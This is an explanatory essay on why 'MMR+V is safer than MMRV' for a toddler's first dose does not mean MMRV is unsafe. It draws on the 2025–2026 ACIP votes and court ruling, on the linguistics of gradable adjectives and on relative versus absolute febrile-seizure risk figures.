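# Relative and Absolute Safety Claims: Why "Vaccine A Is Safer Than Vaccine B" Does Not Mean "Vaccine B Is Unsafe"

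## Two vaccines compared: the claim and the misreading

Children in the United States normally get two doses of vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox), the first at 12 to 15 months of age and the second at 4 to 6 years. Clinics can give each dose as one injection that covers all four diseases (MMRV) or as two injections at the same visit, one against measles, mumps and rubella and one against varicella (MMR+V). US health officials regard the two options as equally protective. After the first dose, febrile seizures, which are convulsions caused by fever in young children, are rare with either option but about twice as common in the week or two after MMRV as after MMR+V.

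"MMR+V is safer than MMRV for a first dose" is a comparative claim, and studies support it for febrile seizures. "MMRV is unsafe" is a threshold claim, meaning that the vaccine's risk exceeds an acceptable limit. The comparison doesn't establish what that limit is or how close MMRV comes to it, so concluding from the comparison alone that MMRV is unsafe is a misreading. The American debate over MMRV since September 2025 helps show what else a reader would need to know to reach that conclusion, because hardly anyone in it disputed the ranking.

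Risk is the share of people in a group who have a given event in a given period, such as the share of toddlers who have a febrile seizure seven to ten days after a first dose of MMRV. The comparator is the group or option against which researchers measure that risk. Most MMRV studies compare with toddlers who had MMR+V, and a different comparator, such as unvaccinated children, would give a different result. An adverse event is a health problem that follows vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused it. If a one-year-old gets an ear infection the week after a shot, runs a fever and has a seizure, the seizure is an adverse event, even though the infection may well have caused it.

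Febrile seizures occur mostly between six months and five years of age and peak at 14 to 18 months, close to the age when American children get their first dose. Most last less than 15 minutes and pass without complications, and most accompany the fevers of ordinary childhood illness, according to safety staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose description appears in the official minutes of the September 2025 *Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP)*. Cody Meissner, a pediatrician on the committee, called the outlook excellent. Kirk Milhoan, another physician on the committee, said a 15-minute seizure feels incredibly long to a family, and Vicky Pebsworth, a third member, cited a 2023 study that raised the possibility of lasting effects.

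### The ranking before 2025

The Food and Drug Administration licensed ProQuad, Merck's MMRV vaccine and the one used in the United States, in September 2005. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts that advises CDC on vaccine use, at first preferred ProQuad to two separate injections because it generally preferred combination vaccines at the time. In February 2008, early results from two studies pointed to extra febrile seizures after the first dose, and ACIP withdrew its preference for ProQuad for both the first and second doses.

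ACIP settled its advice in June 2009. For a first dose before the fourth birthday, doctors could use either option after discussing the benefits and risks of both with the parents, but CDC advised them to give MMR+V unless the parents preferred MMRV. For the second dose, and for a first dose from age four onward, ACIP again generally preferred MMRV.

Practice came to match the advice closely. By 2025, about 85% of toddlers received MMR+V for their first dose, while MMRV made up 75% of second doses at ages 4 to 6. American pediatricians had therefore spent sixteen years treating MMR+V as safer than MMRV for toddlers without treating MMRV as unsafe. MMRV ranked below MMR+V for one-year-olds but above it for five-year-olds, in whom CDC staff saw no added seizure risk and for whom it meant one fewer injection. These rankings make sense only if a vaccine can be less safe than the alternative at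 a given age without being unsafe.

### The votes of September 18 and 19, 2025

The ACIP that reopened the question had new members. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had dismissed all 17 previous members in June 2025 and begun appointing replacements, five of whom joined for the September meeting. Martin Kulldorff, the chair, proposed that for children under four "the combined MMRV vaccine is not recommended" and that they should receive MMR+V.

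Catherine Stein, one of the five newcomers, asked how this differed from the 2009 advice, which already leaned toward separate shots for the first dose. The proposal kept that preference but removed the alternative, along with its federal funding. Jeanne Santoli, who presented on coverage for CDC, explained that Vaccines for Children does not pay for a vaccine labeled "not recommended", even when parent and physician both want it. That federal program buys vaccines for children on Medicaid, uninsured children and some others. Another official warned that the label could also affect private insurance.

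Eight members voted for the proposal, and Hilary Blackburn, Joseph Hibbeln and Meissner voted against it. Robert Malone abstained, citing a legal agreement from his work as an expert witness. The two sides differed over what to do with the ranking. Meissner wanted parents to keep the choice, while Retsef Levi, who introduced the motion, favored whichever option appeared safer.

The committee then voted separately on whether the Vaccines for Children program should stop paying for MMRV for children under four, in line with the recommendation that had just passed. One member voted yes, eight voted no and three abstained. ACIP had thus advised against MMRV for toddlers and, in the same session, voted to keep paying for it for the children who depend on the program.

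Confusion explains much of this. Staff had drafted the resolution late the evening before, and Malone complained that members were voting without a written text. James Pagano found it convoluted that members had to vote no to maintain coverage. The next day Kulldorff said that most members were new to ACIP and might not yet understand some of its technical workings. Pebsworth moved to reconsider, and the motion passed 10–0 with two abstentions. The committee then approved the coverage change 9–0 with three abstentions. Members' understanding of the question had changed, but CDC's minutes record no new seizure data between the two coverage votes.

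### What became of the recommendation

An ACIP vote becomes federal policy only if CDC's director adopts it. Jim O'Neill, then the acting director, adopted this one on October 6, 2025, as ABC News' *CDC drops universal COVID vaccine recommendations, suggests separate MMRV shots* (2025) reported, and CDC's schedule then recommended that toddlers get the chickenpox shot separately. In January 2026, CDC issued an entirely new childhood schedule without consulting ACIP. That schedule did not address combination vaccines such as MMRV, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026).

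The recommendation lasted a little over five months. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued the government over its vaccine decisions, and on March 16, 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts granted part of their request. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026) suspended the new childhood schedule, thirteen of Kennedy's appointments to ACIP and "all votes taken by the now-stayed ACIP". This included the MMRV vote, although the plaintiffs had challenged only three others, on COVID-19 vaccine, hepatitis B vaccine and a preservative in flu vaccine.

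The judge's stated reason for suspending the votes was the committee's make-up. Federal law requires advisory committees to be fairly balanced, and Murphy found that this one probably was not. A parent who had taken the September vote as proof that MMRV is unsafe might take the order as proof that it is safe, and would be wrong for much the same reason. The order temporarily settles who may advise CDC and does not change the findings of the seizure studies.

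CDC then restored the July 2, 2025 versions of its schedules, which predate the vote, along with related guidance for Vaccines for Children, according to MHA's *CDC Restores Immunization Schedules After Federal Court Order*. Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026), updated in late July, lists the MMRV change among those that "presently have no effect". The 2009 advice is back in effect, so parents of a toddler can again choose either option, though the advice leans toward MMR+V.

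It is uncertain whether that will last. The government appealed on April 29, and by late October the docket in Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v Kennedy et al* listed no ruling. At the October 6 hearing in Boston, the government's lawyer argued that the order was keeping ACIP from meeting at all (Raymond 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). The judges also had doubts about the order, and one could not tell what authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. The lawyer asked the court to lift the order on the appointments, but it is unclear whether granting that request would also revive the MMRV vote.

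A new committee could also reconsider the matter. *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, November 10, 2026) reports that HHS, the health department that includes CDC, is accepting nominations for new members until December 31, 2026. It also reports that Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, told a medical conference that ACIP could not meet and that no vaccine policies were moving forward. Separately, an executive order of May 29 directs CDC and ACIP to review the suspended January schedule and update the childhood recommendations as far as the law permits.

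### "A harmful vaccine"

The HHS press release announcing the September vote compares MMRV with separate shots each time it mentions seizures, and never calls the combined vaccine unsafe. Other accounts went beyond that comparison. On the day of the vote, Bloomberg's *CDC Vaccine Panel Votes Against Merck Shot for Kids Under 4* (2025) called the decision a tweak to the schedule, but one that "casts a large shadow over the safety of the shots". Even a careful summary can lose a qualification. The July update from the Congressional Research Service says ACIP recommended against MMRV vaccines but doesn't mention age four, so advice about toddlers reads as advice about the vaccine in general.

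The clearest case is in the minutes. On September 19, before the second coverage vote, Jason Goldman spoke for the American College of Physicians as a liaison member, a representative of a professional society who takes part in ACIP's discussions but does not vote. The committee had just agreed to reconsider its first coverage vote, which conflicted with the recommendation, and Goldman pointed out that this vote mainly affected children from poorer families. He asked whether the outcome meant that these children should get only "what the committee had described as a harmful vaccine", or whether the vote showed that there was "no evidence of harm" from the combined shot and nobody need worry about the risk. He argued for the second reading and wanted the coverage vote to apply to the whole population.

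Goldman had found a real inconsistency, and he was using it to defend parents' access to MMRV. But both of his options treat a comparative claim as an absolute one. One is that MMRV is "harmful." CDC's minutes don't attribute that word to any voting member, though they are a summary and may leave words out. Levi came closest when he spoke of the added adverse events with MMRV and said he favored the option that appeared safer. Calling MMRV "harmful" keeps Levi's concern about adverse events but drops the comparison.

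"No evidence of harm" makes the same mistake in the opposite direction. Only the day before, CDC staff had shown the committee evidence of extra febrile seizures after a first dose of MMRV. When Levi asked that day whether anyone disputed it, Goldman and two other liaison members complained that the discussion had left out matters such as equity, feasibility and the experience of practicing doctors, but the minutes do not record any of them denying the increase. The eight votes on a funding resolution that members had misunderstood were not a finding about seizures either.

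A third description, which fits everything the committee had heard, is that a first dose of MMRV carries a small additional risk of a seizure, frightening but usually brief, compared with MMR+V. People who accept this description can still disagree, as Levi and Meissner did, about whether to let parents choose MMRV. It doesn't support the idea that poorer children were about to get a harmful product, or the idea that the seizure finding had disappeared overnight.

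Nobody offered Goldman that answer, and none of the three people who responded addressed the word "harmful". Levi replied that the chair had already explained the error over the votes, and suggested that the committee spend its time on scientific debate. Hibbeln attributed the problem to confusing wording in the resolution. Kulldorff said that every child, including those in Vaccines for Children, would have access to vaccination against all four diseases.

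## What "safer" and "unsafe" mean

Goldman's question attributed the word "harmful" to a committee that had based its vote on a ranking. To get from the ranking to "harmful", a listener has to move from the comparative form of an adjective ("safer", "taller") to the plain form, which linguists call the positive ("safe", "tall"), and then deny that the plain form applies. Linguists have studied for decades how the two forms relate, and much of what they have found about "tall", "dry" and "clean" also applies to "safe".

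"John is taller than Sue" depends on two heights. "John is tall" depends on John's height and on a standard, the height at which a person counts as tall. The comparison doesn't supply that standard, since John and Sue could both be professional basketball players or both be jockeys. The standard also changes with the group a speaker has in mind. The linguists Kennedy and McNally, in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (2005), give the example of the Mars Pathfinder mission, which was not expensive for a space mission but was expensive among things named Pathfinder, which include compasses and mountain bikes.

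Cariani, Santorio and Wellwood give a numerical example in *Positive gradable adjective ascriptions without positive morphemes*. Suppose a city counts as hot at 100°F or above. If Miami is at 95 and Barcelona at 87, Miami is hotter than Barcelona without being hot. If Miami is at 105 and Barcelona at 110, Miami is hot without being hotter than Barcelona. So "Miami is hotter than Barcelona" does not imply "Miami is hot", or the reverse.

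Safety works the same way, with risk in place of temperature and the highest acceptable risk in place of 100°F. Mile for mile, a scheduled flight is safer than driving, but most people would call both safe. Driving blindfolded at 30 miles an hour is safer than at 60, but neither is safe. Boiled water from a muddy stream is safer than the same water unboiled, and perhaps only the boiled water is safe to drink.

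The ratio between the two risks isn't enough to determine which case applies. In this table, option B always carries twice the risk of option A. The figures and the limit of 10 events per 10,000 people are invented.

| Events per 10,000 people with A | Events per 10,000 people with B | Verdict if the limit is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | Both are safe |
| 8 | 16 | Only A is safe |
| 20 | 40 | Neither is safe |

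"A is safer than B" rules out only the case in which B is safe and A is not, and only when both are judged by the same limit. Sassoon and Toledo, in *Absolute and Relative Adjectives and their Comparison Classes* (2011), repeat an older observation that people expect more of a surgical instrument than of a kitchen knife before they call it clean. A scalpel can therefore be cleaner than a kitchen knife and still not count as clean when the knife does. MMRV and MMR+V do the same job in the same children, so it makes sense to judge them by the same limit.

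You also can't tell from "much safer" whether either vaccine is within the limit. Kennedy and McNally point out that Kim can be much taller than Lee even if both are very short, because "much" measures the gap between them. Claims worded with "compared to" do depend on the size of the gap. Cariani and colleagues, drawing on Kennedy's later work, note that if Al is barely taller than Bill, "Al is taller than Bill" is true, but "Compared to Bill, Al is tall" sounds odd or even false. Likewise, "compared with MMR+V, MMRV is unsafe" is a stronger claim than the ranking, and a speaker who makes it needs to show a large difference.

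### Adjectives with a standard at the end of the scale

Kennedy and McNally sort adjectives by whether they combine naturally with words such as "completely", "fully" and "100%". "Completely tall" sounds odd because the scale of height has no top. "100% pure" and "completely safe" sound natural, while "100% impure" and "completely dangerous" sound odd. By this test the scale for "safe", unlike the scale for "tall", has a top, which is the point at which there is no danger at all.

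They argue that when a scale has an endpoint, the standard is usually that endpoint. A rod is straight if it has no bend, and a countertop is dry if it has no moisture on it. The comparative of such an adjective does entail something about the positive form. "The floor is drier than the countertop" entails that the countertop is not dry, because no floor could be drier than a countertop with no moisture on it.

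If "safe" works like "dry", "A is safer than B" entails that B is not completely safe, because nothing could be safer than a product with no risk. It would therefore be wrong to tell parents that a ranking implies nothing about the lower-ranked vaccine. For MMRV, it would imply only that the vaccine carries some risk, and nobody on the committee had claimed otherwise. The ranking doesn't show whether MMR+V carries any risk.

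The evidence that "safe" belongs with "dry" is fairly weak. Kennedy and McNally give "completely safe" as an example but don't test "safer than", and they concede that "completely" and "totally" sometimes mean little more than "very", as in "totally intrigued by bowling". They also observe that "very" combines badly with adjectives whose standard is at the end of the scale. A region can be very dry, but it is odd to call glasses just out of the dishwasher very dry. People naturally say "very safe", which suggests that "safe" can behave like "dry" as applied to climates. Kennedy and McNally accept that, in this use, one region can be drier than another though both are dry.

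Rotstein and Winter, in *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives* (2004), take a middle position, with "safe" and "dangerous" as their leading pair. On their account, a thing is safe if its danger doesn't exceed a zero point that depends on the context. They illustrate this with a piece of cloth, which someone getting dressed considers clean if it has no visible spots, while a nurse who needs a bandage considers it clean only if it is sterile. Two things can therefore both be clean, or both be safe, and still differ in how clean or safe they are. In their best-known example, two towels are both clean, but the red one is cleaner. This would be a contradiction if "clean" always meant perfectly clean, but most people don't hear it as one.

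Linguists use "relative" and "absolute" differently from doctors, which can mislead readers with a medical background. Kennedy and McNally call "tall" a relative adjective because its standard depends on context, and "dry" an absolute adjective because its standard is an end of the scale. In medicine, relative and absolute risk are two ways of expressing how far one group's risk differs from another's, by dividing or by subtracting. A doctor can support "MMR+V is safer" with either kind of figure, but neither bears on whether "safe" is an absolute adjective. Engineers use the words in a third way. According to the encyclopedia entry *Safety Engineering*, absolute safety is certainty that no harm will occur, while relative safety means that harm is unlikely but possible, and engineers can achieve only the relative kind.

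### The misreading, premise by premise

For a toddler's first dose, the full argument from the ranking to a verdict on MMRV would run as follows:

1. MMR+V is safer than MMRV.
2. If one option is safer than another, the other is not completely safe.
3. So MMRV is not completely safe.
4. So MMRV is not safe.
5. Whatever is not safe is unsafe.
6. Nobody should use an unsafe vaccine.
7. So nobody should use MMRV.

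The conclusion that MMRV is not completely safe is sound, because studies support the ranking for febrile seizures and the rule about "completely safe" follows from the countertop reasoning.

Without "completely", "not safe" is ambiguous. It can mean "not free of all risk", which is true of MMRV, or "too risky to use", which is what people have in mind when they agree that nobody should use an unsafe vaccine. The argument uses the first meaning to get from the ranking to "not safe" and the second to get from "unsafe" to the advice. Logicians call this equivocation. Each premise is believable on one of the two meanings, but no single meaning makes them all believable.

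This becomes clear if a speaker uses one meaning throughout. Suppose "unsafe" means "carrying some risk". Then MMRV is unsafe, but so are MMR+V and driving to the clinic. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, says in a safety guide that absolute safety is "an impossibility". The rule that nobody should use an unsafe vaccine would then exclude every vaccine, so no one who recommends MMR+V can accept it.

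If "unsafe" means "above the acceptable limit", the rule against unsafe vaccines becomes reasonable, but a vaccine that ranks lower is no longer necessarily unsafe, as the top row of the table shows. To repair the argument, a speaker would have to add that MMRV's risk is above the limit. That claim is about MMRV alone, and if it is true, MMRV is unsafe regardless of how it ranks.

Someone might hold that a safer alternative lowers the limit on acceptable risk, so that a risk worth taking when there is no other vaccine is not worth taking when there is a safer one. Levi's preference for whichever option appeared safer is close to this view. But the view is about which risks are worth taking and doesn't follow from the meaning of "safer", so anyone who holds it has to argue for it separately.

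The inference from "not safe" to "unsafe" or "dangerous" is also weaker than it looks. Rotstein and Winter describe a bumpy road that a careful driver could manage as "certainly not safe" but almost dangerous, so something can be not safe without being dangerous. Without other information, though, people tend to treat such pairs as if there were no middle. "John is not sick; therefore, he is healthy" sounds fine, while "John is not tall; therefore, he is short" does not. A listener who has accepted that a vaccine is "not safe" is likely to conclude that it is dangerous unless someone points out the middle ground.

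In *How Safe Is ‘Safe?’*, a Los Alamos Daily Post columnist complains about the same switch. In public disputes, the columnist writes, "safe" shifts without notice between an all-or-nothing meaning and a matter of degree, sometimes "in the pause between a question and the reply".

### Loose talk and the strict view

Someone might defend the misreading by arguing that only the strict meaning of "safe" is correct. On this view, people who call a vaccine "safe" are speaking loosely, and the parent who concludes that MMRV is "not safe" is being exact.

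Kennedy and McNally do take roughly this view of words like "empty". People say "the theater is empty tonight" when a few people are sitting in a large theater. This is strictly false but close enough to the truth for the purpose, and how close it has to be depends on things like the size of the theater and the expected audience. They also describe a joke that works only because "empty" has a strict meaning. Someone offers to replace a friend's empty beer glass, and the friend protests that there are still a few drops in it.

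Reading "safe" strictly as "completely safe" doesn't justify the misreading. A theater with three people in it is not strictly empty, since a theater with nobody in it is emptier, but it doesn't follow that the first theater is crowded. It follows only that somebody is there. Likewise, denying that MMRV is completely safe implies only that it carries some risk.

In 1975, according to Sassoon and Toledo's summary, the philosopher Peter Unger argued that people generally speak falsely when they call something flat or full. If the same is true of "safe", then no vaccine is safe, and "A is safer than B" does entail that B is not safe, but A is not safe either. A parent who adopts Unger's view can still say "MMRV is not safe", but can't use that as a reason to prefer MMR+V, because the same is true of MMR+V.

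David Lewis, another philosopher, replied to Unger in 1979 that a surface is flat if it has no bumps apart from the ones we are ignoring. This may be the most useful account for the vaccine case. If "safe" means "without any risk apart from the ones we are ignoring", a parent who has never heard of febrile seizures after vaccination can truly say that MMRV is safe. Once the parent learns about the seizures from news of the committee's vote, the same sentence no longer sounds true, although the risk has not changed. The parent should then apply the stricter standard to MMR+V as well, because toddlers also have febrile seizures after separate shots, though less often.

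The order in which people hear things seems to matter for the same reason. Sassoon and Toledo agree that it is natural to say that both towels are clean but the red one is cleaner. They find it odd to say that the red towel is cleaner than the blue one but both are clean. According to Siu, in *‘Absolute’ Adjectives in Belief Contexts*, their explanation draws on Lewis's idea that people can switch to a finer measure mid-conversation but not so easily back to a coarser one. If so, "both are safe" will sound like backpedaling to an audience that has just heard the two vaccines ranked, even though it may be true.

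Siu has a further objection to the idea that "clean" strictly means "perfectly clean". We can say that Mary believes both towels are clean but the red one is cleaner, without accusing her of contradicting herself. We may mean this in two ways. Suppose Mary's employer counts a towel as clean once staff have boiled and disinfected it five times, and Mary thinks the blue towel has had five rounds and the red one six. Then she believes both are clean by the company's standard, whatever she thinks of that standard. Or suppose we see Mary, who loves animals, wipe a pig's face with the blue towel and keep the red one for herself. Then we mean that both are clean by her own standard, and we can say so without knowing what it is. Siu argues that the theory of loose talk cannot account for this second use, because a speaker who doesn't know Mary's standard can't know how much looseness to allow.

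Reports of what experts think about vaccines are ambiguous in the same way. "The committee thinks MMRV is unsafe" may mean that members judged the risk to be above their own limit, or that they accepted a finding that puts the risk above the speaker's limit. A parent who would not accept any avoidable seizure could truthfully say this in the second sense, and a neighbor could easily hear it in the first. The neighbor would then misunderstand the committee's opinion, even if the parent, the neighbor and the committee all agreed about the seizures.

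### "More dangerous than"

"MMRV is more dangerous than MMR+V" and "MMR+V is safer than MMRV" are not interchangeable, even though they rank the vaccines in the same order. The ranking works like height: if one building is taller than another, the other is shorter.

Kennedy and McNally observe that adjectives at the opposite end of these scales need only a minimal amount of the property. "The floor is wetter than the countertop" entails that the floor is wet, since a completely dry floor couldn't be wetter than anything. If "dangerous" works like "wet", "MMRV is more dangerous" entails that MMRV is dangerous, but only in the sense that it carries some danger.

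Rotstein and Winter's examples suggest that "the red shirt is dirtier than the blue shirt", said without context, implies that both shirts are dirty. It is strange to say that the blue shirt is clean and the red one is dirtier. They also cite a contrast between "Mary is uglier than Sue", which implies that both are unattractive, and "Sue is more beautiful than Mary", which doesn't imply that both are beautiful. A speaker who says that MMRV is more dangerous than MMR+V therefore risks making both vaccines sound dangerous, including the one the speaker recommends.

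Even when the comparison uses "dangerous", the misreading is still wrong on Rotstein and Winter's theory. They allow the point at which something counts as dangerous to lie well above zero, so the bumpy road can have some danger and be only "almost dangerous". They also admit that a dirty shirt is, strictly, "dirtier" than a clean one. They suggest that listeners adjust their idea of "clean" to make sense of such a sentence, though they say this hypothesis needs more evidence. The speaker is committed only to some danger, and the choice of word suggests that it is a lot. Similarly, Cariani and colleagues mention that "hotter than" and "warmer than" put cities in the same order, but some people feel that "Miami is hotter than Barcelona" implies that Miami is hot.

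### Safer in what respect

Safety claims tend to lose other qualifications besides "completely." The finding behind the MMRV debate is about febrile seizures in toddlers during a period of a week or two after the first dose, but "MMR+V is safer than MMRV" leaves out all of these details.

Hansson writes in *Safe Design* that discussions of safety need to specify what it means to be "safe against something". A bicycle helmet can protect well against one kind of blow and badly against another. Sassoon notes in *Tests of scale structure theory in dimensional and multidimensional adjectives* that standard theories tie each adjective to a single dimension in a given context, such as height, but that people can read many adjectives along one dimension or several. "Safer" is one of these adjectives, since it may mean "less likely to lead to a febrile seizure" or "better on the whole, all risks considered".

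Inferring that something is true in general because it is true in one respect is an old fallacy. Aristotle describes it in *Sophistical Refutations*, a treatise on deceptive arguments. A dark-skinned man with white teeth is white with respect to his teeth, but a debater who concludes that the man is white has dropped the qualifier that made the statement true. Later logicians called the fallacy *secundum quid*, Latin for "in a certain respect".

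"Safe" and "unsafe" are especially prone to it because they treat exceptions differently. Rotstein and Winter report the observation that a man is healthy only if all of his organs are healthy, but sick if even one of them is sick. If "safe" works like "healthy", a product that is unsafe in one respect can't be called safe. Someone who hears about febrile seizures may then stop calling the vaccine safe at all and forget which risk was the reason.

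A speaker can call something safe and still name an exception. Rotstein and Winter note that a man can be "healthy except for an occasional flu", while "sick except for his healthy leg" makes little sense. Similarly, a doctor can say that MMRV is safe except for a small extra risk of febrile seizures after a toddler's first dose. This is still a threshold claim, and the doctor needs evidence for it beyond the ranking, but it specifies the risk, the dose and the age group.

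Leaving out a qualification is harmless if it doesn't affect the comparison. If MMRV and MMR+V were alike in every other way that matters to a toddler, "safer as regards febrile seizures" would amount to "safer" for that toddler. MMR+V requires an extra injection, but a parent could reasonably think this drawback too minor to change which option is safer overall. Leaving out the age and dose does matter, because the seizure finding doesn't extend to second doses at ages 4 to 6.

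The mother of a five-year-old who hears from another parent that MMRV is unsafe, with no mention of age, might ask for two injections instead of one, to protect her child from a risk that the studies found in one-year-olds.

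## Relative and absolute differences in risk

A safety ranking doesn't show parents how much safer the higher-ranked vaccine is. Researchers can express that as a relative or an absolute difference in risk, and the two leave very different impressions. In one study of toddlers, MMRV doubled the risk, compared with MMR+V, of a febrile seizure 7 to 10 days after the first dose. This increase amounted to one extra febrile seizure for every 2,300 toddlers who got MMRV instead of MMR+V.

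### The four figures and how they fit together

*Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* (Klein, Fireman and colleagues, 2010) compared 83,107 children aged 12 to 23 months who had MMRV with 376,354 who had MMR+V. The data came from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a CDC-sponsored system that monitors vaccine safety through the medical records of several large health care organizations. *Use of Combination Measles, Mumps, Rubella, and Varicella Vaccine* (Marin, Broder and colleagues), the report that set out the 2009 advice, gives the rates of febrile seizures in days 7 to 10 as 8.5 per 10,000 children after MMRV and 4.2 per 10,000 after MMR+V.

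The base rate is the risk in the comparator group, here 4.2 per 10,000. The other figures follow from it and from the risk with MMRV:

- Relative risk = risk with MMRV ÷ base rate = 8.5 ÷ 4.2 = 2.0
- Risk difference = risk with MMRV − base rate = 8.5 − 4.2 = 4.3 per 10,000
- Number needed to harm = 1 ÷ risk difference = 10,000 ÷ 4.3, or about 2,300

The relative risk and the risk difference are linked. By definition, the risk with MMRV equals the base rate times the relative risk. Subtracting the base rate gives (base rate × relative risk) − base rate, which simplifies to:

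**Risk difference = base rate × (relative risk − 1)**

Klein and colleagues calculated their risk difference by adjusting the relative risk for age, study site, calendar year and respiratory virus season, then applying it to the rate after MMR+V. They adjusted it because doctors and parents, rather than random assignment, had determined which vaccine each child got, and because many of the MMR+V children had been vaccinated years earlier. The adjusted figures were also a relative risk of 2.0 and a risk difference of 4.3 per 10,000.

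The formula shows why "doubles the risk" means little without a base rate. When the relative risk is 2, the risk difference equals the base rate, whatever that is:

| Base rate | Risk after doubling | People per extra event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 4.2 in 10,000 (febrile seizure, days 7 to 10 after MMR+V) | 8.4 in 10,000 | about 2,400 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 100 |
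| 40 in 100 | 80 in 100 | 2 or 3 |

A headline about a doubled risk would be accurate for every row, but readers couldn't tell from it how large the risk was. British women had the same problem in 1995, when they read that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. A risk above 50% cannot double, since no risk can exceed 100%.

The same thing happens with benefits. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) works through older data on blood pressure drugs. Over five years, treated patients had 0.6 times the stroke risk of untreated patients, whether their blood pressure was mildly or moderately raised. In the mild group, 15 in 1,000 untreated patients had a stroke, and doctors had to treat 167 people to prevent one. In the moderate group, 200 in 1,000 untreated patients had a stroke, and doctors had to treat 13.

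Base rates can also differ from child to child. Children whose parents or siblings have had seizures are more prone to febrile seizures. If such a child's risk after MMR+V is three times the average, and MMRV doubles it, the extra risk is about 13 per 10,000, compared with 4 for the average child. Klein and colleagues' data give some support to the idea that the doubling applies to these children too. If the relative risk is the same with and without a family history, the share of febrile seizure cases with a family history should be similar after either option. Among cases whose family history was recorded, 30% of those after MMRV and 29% of those after MMR+V had relatives with seizures. This is a weak test, though, because nearly half the charts lacked the information. Since 2009, ACIP has listed a personal or family history of seizures as a reason for caution with MMRV, and such children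 generally get separate shots.

### How the time window changes the figures

In September 2025, CDC's John Su showed the committee results for several time windows. The table combines those results, from Su (2025), *Febrile Seizures following Measles, Mumps, Rubella, and Varicella (MMRV) vaccine*, with the six-week result from Marin and colleagues. It includes a second study, which Merck sponsored. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time.

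| Study | Days after first dose | Relative risk | Extra febrile seizures per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine Safety Datalink | 7–10 | 2.0 (1.4 to 2.9) | 4.3 (2.6 to 5.6) |
| Vaccine Safety Datalink | 0–30 | 1.4 (1.1 to 2.0) | 4.7 (0.7 to 7.6) |
| Vaccine Safety Datalink | 0–42 | 1.5 (1.1 to 1.9) | 6.2 (2.0 to 9.5) |
| Merck | 5–12 | 2.2 (1.0 to 4.7) | 3.8 (0.3 to 7.4) |
| Merck | 0–30 | 1.1 (0.7 to 1.7) | 1.3 (−4.5 to 7.0) |

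In the Datalink study, counting seizures over a month instead of four days cut the relative risk from 2.0 to 1.4 but barely changed the risk difference. This is because the vaccines cause fever mostly during a short period. The weakened measles virus in both MMR and MMRV multiplies most between 6 and 12 days after the injection, and fevers and seizures peak at about that time. Toddlers also have febrile seizures throughout the month from ear infections and colds, and these should be about equally common with either option.

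Suppose ordinary illness causes 8 febrile seizures per 10,000 toddlers in the 27 days outside the peak. Adding these to each group gives 16.5 for MMRV and 12.2 for MMR+V. The difference is still 4.3, but the ratio falls to 1.35, close to what Klein and colleagues found. If ordinary illness kept causing seizures at that rate for a year, the ratio would be about 1.04 and the difference would still be 4.3. MMRV would cause the same number of extra seizures, but the totals would include many more seizures that neither vaccine caused.

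The risk difference in the table rises to 6.2 over six weeks. A few of the extra seizures may fall just outside days 7 to 10, or the rise may be due to chance. The confidence interval is much wider for the longer windows, because they include more seizures from other causes, which add random variation to the count. Klein and colleagues divided the rest of the six weeks into five intervals and found no significant increase in any of them. They warn against reading the raised six-week ratio as a sign that the risk lasts six weeks.

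Each figure should therefore be reported with its time window, and even official accounts have mixed up the windows. The HHS press release about the September vote gave the excess for days 7 to 10 as "approximately five more febrile seizures per 10,000 doses", which is closer to the estimate for days 0 to 30 (4.7) than to the one for days 7 to 10 (4.3). In its minutes, CDC says Merck's study found an increase in days 5 to 12, but then gives the relative risk (1.1) and the excess (1.3 per 10,000) for days 0 to 30. Someone who read only the minutes would conclude that Merck had found almost no increase in risk.

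Whether a risk counts as rare also depends on how long after vaccination it is measured. CDC's *Policy Recommendations for Use of Measles, Mumps, Rubella, and Varicella (MMRV) Vaccine*, a briefing for the September meeting, calls febrile seizures after MMRV rare, at 7 to 8.5 per 10,000 vaccinations. Nicola Klein told HealthDay (2010) that, despite the doubling, the risk after any measles-containing vaccine was "still less than one in 1,000 doses". Both statements hold for the days when the risk peaks. Over the whole month in Merck's study, the rate was 14 per 10,000 after MMRV and 13 per 10,000 after MMR+V. Both rates are above one in 1,000, mostly because they include seizures that would have happened anyway.

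Su's slides also include a relative risk of 7.6 for seizures after MMRV. This figure compares days 8 to 10 with other days after the same vaccine, and it came from a search for the days on which seizures clustered. The same search gave 4.0 for MMR+V. A parent could easily mistake 7.6 for MMRV's risk relative to MMR+V, which would overstate that ratio almost fourfold.

### How certain the figures are

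Merck's researchers matched 31,298 toddlers who had MMRV with 31,298 who had MMR+V, by age, sex and calendar date of vaccination. A separate committee reviewed the possible seizures. In days 5 to 12, the rates were 7.0 per 10,000 after MMRV and 3.2 per 10,000 after MMR+V, or about 22 seizures and 10. With so few events, the confidence interval for the relative risk is wide. *Issues in pediatric vaccine-preventable diseases in low- to middle-income countries* gives it as 1.04 to 4.65, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no increase to more than a fourfold one. For the risk difference, the range is from one extra seizure per 33,000 toddlers to one per 1,400.

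Over 0 to 30 days, the rates imply about 44 seizures after MMRV and 40 after MMR+V. Ordinary illness alone doesn't explain why the risk difference fell by two-thirds. Outside the peak days, the MMRV group had about 22 seizures and the MMR+V group about 30. MMRV is unlikely to have prevented any, and chance could easily produce a gap of eight among some fifty seizures. Klein and colleagues attribute the difference between this result and their own to Merck's smaller sample and to different definitions of a seizure.

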